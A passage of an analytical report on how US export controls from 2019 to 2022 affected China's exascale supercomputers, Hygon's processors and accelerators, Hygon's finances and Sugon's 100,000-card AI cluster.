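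Dongarra dates the start of work on the new hardware to 2023, after Sugon's delivery date had passed. A 256-node pilot system was running by August 2025, when *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reported results from it, and the TOP500 entry lists 2025 as the installation year. Shenzhen therefore waited about three years longer than planned.

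### The April 2021 listings

The 2019 rule may not explain those three years, because the United States restricted the Shenzhen centre itself during that time. On 8 April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations, on the same terms as Sugon. Four were national supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three were chip designers: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center.

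BIS said the seven organisations had bought American goods for activities that supported China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It did not say which of these each one had supported. In the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Secretary Gina Raimondo argued that supercomputers were vital to nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

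The 2021 rule would have threatened Sugon's project even if BIS had never listed Sugon. It covers transfers inside China as well as exports, so Sugon would have needed a licence to deliver any part subject to the EAR to the Shenzhen centre, and BIS would probably have refused. The late start on the building is another possible cause of the delay, though the centre may have put off construction because it had no machine to install. AMD had also decided earlier not to license any more designs, so Hygon had to achieve the extra performance on its own.

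The 2019 rule is still the most likely to have disrupted the project first. It took effect nearly two years before the 2021 rule, while Hygon still had to more than double the speed of its accelerator, and by early 2021 Qian was already describing a changed design. The 2019 rule probably ended the AMD-based version of the machine and caused some of the three-year delay, though there is no good way to estimate how much. That delay did not hold back China's arrival at exascale, because OceanLight had reportedly reached it before the 2021 rule existed.

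### Chinese chips and Chinese secrecy

China had begun moving to its own processors before the listing. Two of the three prototypes had Chinese chips in 2018, and The Next Platform described the country's several home-grown processors and networks as a hedge against dependence on the United States. But US pressure probably did change the outcome in Shenzhen. The centre there had planned to buy a machine with AMD-derived processors and ended up with LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer, whose chip was reportedly designed with Huawei. BIS had listed Huawei in 2019 and the centre in 2021, in a rule that gives the name of LineShine's builder, the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, as one of the centre's aliases.

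China also stopped publishing its best results. DatacenterDynamics repeats a report that two Chinese machines, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, were on the provisional TOP500 list in 2019 before their owners withdrew them. Either would have taken first place from the American machine Summit, at 149 petaflops. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 never appeared on the list. The outside world learned of them from leaks and from papers their users submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award.

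Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. Some of The Next Platform's sources instead suspected pride, because Frontier would soon have pushed a Chinese machine out of first place. Fear of sanctions is the better explanation, because the exascale machines were also missing from China's own top-100 list, as insideHPC reported in January 2025, and no American machine could overtake them there. The 2019 rule may well have added to that fear, because BIS had used Sugon's public statements against the company. But the withdrawals happened in the same year as the rule, and without exact dates it is unclear whether the rule caused them. NUDT's 2015 listing had already given Chinese builders a reason to be careful.

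By 2026 the Shenzhen centre had less to lose from publicity, because it was already on the Entity List and its machine reportedly used no Western parts that Washington could cut off. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the machine's TOP500 ranking showed Beijing's wish to display self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI. Hygon's processors appeared in the TOP500 that November for the first time since 2018, in a China Telecom system, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian trade report. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing from the ranking. Kahaner thought this secrecy hurt the United States, and in 2022 he suggested loosening the restrictions on the Wuxi centre in return for a "deeper glimpse" of China's machines.

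## Did the listing hold back Hygon and Sugon?

The listing seems to have set back Hygon's chips without hurting its business. Its processor cores are probably still several years behind AMD's, but its revenue in 2024 was 24 times its 2019 level. Some observers say the listing crippled Hygon, which lost any prospect of getting AMD's later designs, then lost access to the best foreign factories, and has trailed AMD and Intel ever since. Others argue that its engineers had already learned enough from the Zen licence to carry on alone, and that American restrictions left Hygon and Sugon with fewer foreign rivals in their home market.

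The 2019 rule was only partly responsible for how Hygon and Sugon fared afterward. AMD had already decided not to license any more designs, so Hygon would have had to improve the core by itself anyway. Losing access to foreign factories probably hurt more, and much of that restriction came from a later rule.

### From Dhyana to the C86-5G

Dhyana, the chip from the AMD licence, had up to 32 cores. The C86-7490, from the C86-4G generation, has up to 64, as Mujtaba reported in *Hygon C86-7490 CPU Features Up To 64 "AMD Zen" Cores*. TweakTown's *China's new Hygon C86-7490* describes the chip's core as a customised first-generation Zen, very similar to Zen+, AMD's light revision from 2018. So Hygon doubled the number of cores and moved to newer memory, but the core design barely advanced. AMD had been selling 64-core server chips since 2019.

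The C86-5G, which Hygon presented in June 2026, is a bigger change.

| | Dhyana | C86-7490 | C86-5G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cores | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Threads per core | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Core design | First-generation Zen | Customised Zen, close to Zen+ | "New microarchitecture", according to Hygon |

(A core that runs several threads can work on one while another waits for data.)

*Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026) also reports claims that the chip supports AVX-512, a set of instructions that handle eight 64-bit numbers at once, and has a peak of 10 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic. Hygon's promotional material gives 32 operations per core per clock cycle. At that rate, 128 cores would need a clock speed of about 2.4 gigahertz to reach 10 teraflops. That speed is ordinary for a server chip, so the peak figure is believable.

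First-generation Zen manages only eight such operations per cycle and lacks AVX-512, so Hygon's engineers must have rebuilt a large part of the core. Their design could still have started from first-generation Zen, as AMD's own later cores did, although TechRadar's *Chinese CPU vendor swaps AMD Zen architecture for homegrown one* calls the chip a complete break from Zen.

AMD's recent licensing gains, which probably came from Hygon's group, equalled about 4% of Hygon's revenue in both 2023 and 2024. That steady share is rough evidence that Hygon was still paying royalties on most of what it sold. If the C86-5G contains nothing derived from Zen, AMD's gains should shrink relative to Hygon's revenue as the new chip replaces the older ones.

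### How far behind is it?

Hygon says the C86-5G does at least 15% more work per clock cycle than its predecessor, having previously advertised 17%, according to Wccftech. AMD claimed 15% for Zen 2 over the original Zen in 2019, then 19%, 13% and 16% for the next three designs:

- 1.15 × 1.19 × 1.13 × 1.16 ≈ 1.79

By AMD's own figures, Zen 5 does almost 80% more work per cycle than first-generation Zen. If TweakTown is right about the C86-7490, Hygon's new core is roughly level with Zen 2, and Zen 5 does about 50% more work per cycle. This puts Hygon's core design closer to the designs of 2019 than to those of 2026, but the estimate is crude because each company chose its own tests and Hygon may have improved the older core more than TweakTown's description implies.

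The gap in core counts is smaller. AMD has sold 128-core Zen 5 chips since 2024, as Heise's *Hygon C86-5G* points out, so Hygon was less than two years behind. Intel's next server chip will have up to 256 cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores*.

Every performance figure for the C86-5G comes from Hygon or Sugon. On 15 June 2026, Sugon launched a server platform with a Chinese processor that has the same specification as the C86-5G, with 128 cores and 512 threads. Sugon said the platform matched leading foreign systems, without naming any. It also reported that a kilometre-scale weather model ran 1.95 times as fast as on its current platform, and industrial simulations 1.86 times as fast. If the current platform uses 64-core chips, doubling the number of cores could account for almost all of these gains. The gains are useful to customers,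 but they are weak evidence that the cores themselves are better.

### The October 2022 controls

After the 2019 listing, foreign factories could still sell the listed companies products that were not subject to the EAR. This gap mattered a great deal to a company that pays others to make its chips. BIS greatly narrowed it with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

The rule attached a new "footnote 4" to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including all five of the June 2019 additions. For these organisations, US licensing now covers many more foreign-made goods, including those made directly from certain American technology or software, or with major equipment derived from it. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

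Advanced chip factories around the world depend on American tools, so this rule reaches Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading contract chipmaker, even when it sells a chip with no American parts. BIS explained that many supercomputer components based on American technology "are not produced in the United States", and that more conventional controls would not effectively limit the American contribution. BIS was in effect admitting that the earlier listings had not been enough.

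The same rule introduced a control on supercomputers, whoever builds them. It defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 6,400 square feet of floor space). Suppliers need a licence to provide covered items for such a machine in China, or for its parts, and BIS again presumes denial. Sugon's customers therefore can't avoid the restrictions by buying the components themselves.

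BIS also restricted the equipment and American expertise that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. This made it harder for them to catch up with the best foreign factories just as Hygon lost access to those factories.

### Who makes Hygon's chips?

There is little public evidence on whether the listing held back Hygon and Sugon. AMD had designed the original chip for GlobalFoundries' process, and after June 2019 GlobalFoundries needed a licence to sell Hygon US-made chips. It is not clear who made later generations, or on what process.

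The manufacturer of the C86-5G is also unknown, according to Heise. Its obvious guess is the 7-nanometre process of SMIC, a Chinese company, because TSMC is off limits. That inference is sensible, but it is based on ruling out alternatives, not on examining the chip. If it is right, Hygon's process is at least a generation behind those used by AMD and Intel, which would limit the chip's speed and efficiency even with a good core.

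Hygon's accounts show that it is working hard to secure supplies. In the first nine months of 2026, its advance payments to suppliers rose from 2.9 billion yuan to 5.9 billion, and its inventories from 6.4 billion to 8.9 billion, Zhang Yaqi (2026) reported in *海光信息Q3营收同比增长45.46%，AI驱动高端芯片需求持续攀升*. Hygon said it was stocking up to meet its sales plans and guarantee delivery. Doubling advance payments in nine months suggests that manufacturing capacity is scarce, although a company with fast-growing sales would do some of this anyway.

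### The accelerators

Hygon's DCU accelerators probably descend from an AMD graphics design, though the evidence is circumstantial. They use AMD's HIP programming interface. Each DCU in the ORISE supercomputer supplies about 7 teraflops, close to the 7.4 AMD listed for its 2018 MI60 accelerator. The first DCU and the MI60 also both have up to 64 compute units and 32 gigabytes of memory.

Hygon could have adopted HIP just to run existing programs, but it is much less likely to have arrived at the same layout and nearly the same speed independently. It is less clear how Hygon obtained the design, because public accounts of the 2016 deal concern server processors. One possible route is AMD's second agreement with its partners, in March 2017, which covered further intellectual property.

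The later DCUs are harder to judge. Ren Tianqin (2026) writes on an investors' blog that the third generation is in wide commercial use and that a fourth, due in the second half of 2026, will double its performance, but these claims read like the company's own marketing.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues used an unnamed Chinese system with 45,056 accelerators. The system's figures imply that each accelerator delivers roughly 67 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic, about the same as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. If the accelerators are Hygon's, the company has made real progress since ORISE. The comparison does not extend to AI, which mostly uses lower-precision arithmetic that the H100 performs many times faster than 32-bit arithmetic.

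### Hygon's money

Hygon went public on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, on 12 August 2022. According to its share-sale notice (2022), it offered 300 million new shares at 36 yuan each, for a total of 10.8 billion yuan before costs. The Entity List does not restrict investment, so it did not block the sale.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
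| 2019 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| 2020 | 1.02 | −0.04 |
| 2021 | 2.31 | 0.33 |
| 2022 | 5.13 | 0.80 |
| 2023 | 6.01 | 1.26 |
| 2024 | 9.16 | 1.93 |
| 2025 | 9.49 (January to September) | 2.54 (full year) |
| 2026, January to September | 14.95 | 2.85 |

The 2025 profit is calculated from Hygon's 2025 annual report, which lists dividends of 557 million yuan, equal to 21.88% of net profit. The 2026 figures come from its third-quarter 2026 report.

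Hygon's revenue growth slowed to 17% in 2023, after revenue more than doubled the year before. The timing fits the October 2022 controls, which could have forced Hygon to find a new manufacturer. But weak demand could also have slowed growth, and any setback from the controls lasted about a year.

Subsidies account for little of Hygon's profit. Government grants outside its regular business came to 269 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, about 7% of its pre-tax profit. Its main financial weakness is cash. Operating cash flow fell to minus 2.4 billion yuan, from plus 2.3 billion a year earlier, partly because of stockpiling, and Hygon borrowed to cover part of the difference. It still spent 4.5 billion yuan, or 30% of revenue, on research and development.

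### Did the listing protect Hygon's market?

The listing affected demand for Hygon's chips only indirectly. The 2019 rule stopped American companies from supplying Hygon, but Chinese banks and telecoms companies could still buy servers with Intel or AMD processors. Beijing's policy of replacing foreign technology did more than the listing to steer them towards Hygon. Hygon attributes its recent growth to demand for AI and to a shift from "policy-driven" to "market-driven" purchases of domestic chips.

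The October 2022 rule protected Hygon more directly than the 2019 listing did. It made Hygon's accelerators harder to manufacture, but it also removed some of their strongest competitors by restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The 2019 listing may have added to demand by showing Chinese customers that the US government could cut off a supplier overnight, but they had already learned that from Huawei's listing five weeks earlier.

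The protection is far from complete. Ren puts Hygon's share of China's server processor market at 15.2% in the first quarter of 2026, the largest of any Chinese company, and the combined share of all Chinese suppliers at 43.6%. If those figures are right, foreign chips still had more than half the market. In AI chips, Ren puts Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28% for the first half of the year, so Hygon's accelerators also face a much larger domestic rival.

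### Sugon and the failed merger

Sugon has grown far more slowly than Hygon, with revenue rising from 9.5 billion yuan in 2019 to 13.1 billion in 2024. Its profits also depend heavily on sources other than selling computers. It reported a net profit of 1.91 billion yuan for 2024, but only 1.37 billion without one-off items, which include government grants. That 1.37 billion includes 540 million from Sugon's 27.96% share of Hygon's profit. Without the one-off items and the Hygon share, less than half of the reported profit remains.

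That stake has become more valuable as Hygon has grown. The same percentage of Hygon's 2025 profit comes to about 710 million yuan. So Sugon has gained from Hygon's success even though the listing disrupted its own exascale plans.

The United States has also continued to restrict Sugon's suppliers. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added four companies to the Entity List, with footnote 4, because they had provided "significant manufacturing capabilities" to Sugon. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* names them as Henan Dingxin, Nettrix, Suma Technology and Suma-USI Electronics, and says they had also supplied Sugon with Intel and Nvidia hardware and Microsoft software. If so, Sugon had got around at least part of the 2019 rule.

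In May 2025 Hygon and Sugon announced that Hygon, the chip designer, would absorb Sugon, its original customer, through a share swap. They abandoned the merger in December 2025, saying that market conditions had changed considerably and that the time was not right. That explanation gives no indication that US controls were a cause, and a merger would have done little to ease them because both companies were already under the same licensing terms.

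### The Sugon 8000

The two companies still work together closely. On 10 July 2026 Sugon announced that it had completed the Sugon 8000, a cluster for 100,000 accelerator cards, and connected it to China's national supercomputing network. The People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 "超级大脑"运转起来* (2026) links the cluster to the network's core site in Zhengzhou and says that it ran at full load within its first week, handling more than 150,000 jobs a day.

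Sugon has not clearly said whose cards these are. In *国内首个十万卡AI超集群"曙光8000"来了*, a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Chen (2026) says only that "Hygon and other domestic chips" underpin the system, which could mean Hygon processors alongside another company's accelerators. Hygon DCUs are the most likely choice for most of the cards, because the cluster handles everything from 64-bit scientific arithmetic to 8-bit AI work, and Sugon has built machines around DCUs since 2018.

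All the performance claims except one about storage come from Sugon or state media. Chen reports that Sugon's storage system came first in two categories of the IO500, an international ranking of how fast machines read and write data, not how fast they calculate. Chen gives no Linpack score and no speed for the individual cards. The number 100,000 shows that Sugon can assemble a very large system, but without those figures we can't compare its performance with that of American clusters of a similar size, the first of which was running in 2024.

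It isn't certain that all 100,000 cards were in place. Chen insists on a "real" 100,000, while *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a system "capable of supporting" that many. Chen says more than 70 applications have scaled to 10,000 cards, which is a serious achievement but only a tenth of the machine. Sugon has nevertheless begun work on a second cluster of the same size with a Beijing research institute. The first would almost certainly count as a supercomputer under the 2022 rule, since even 100,000 of Hygon's earliest DCUs would have had a combined peak of about 700 petaflops.
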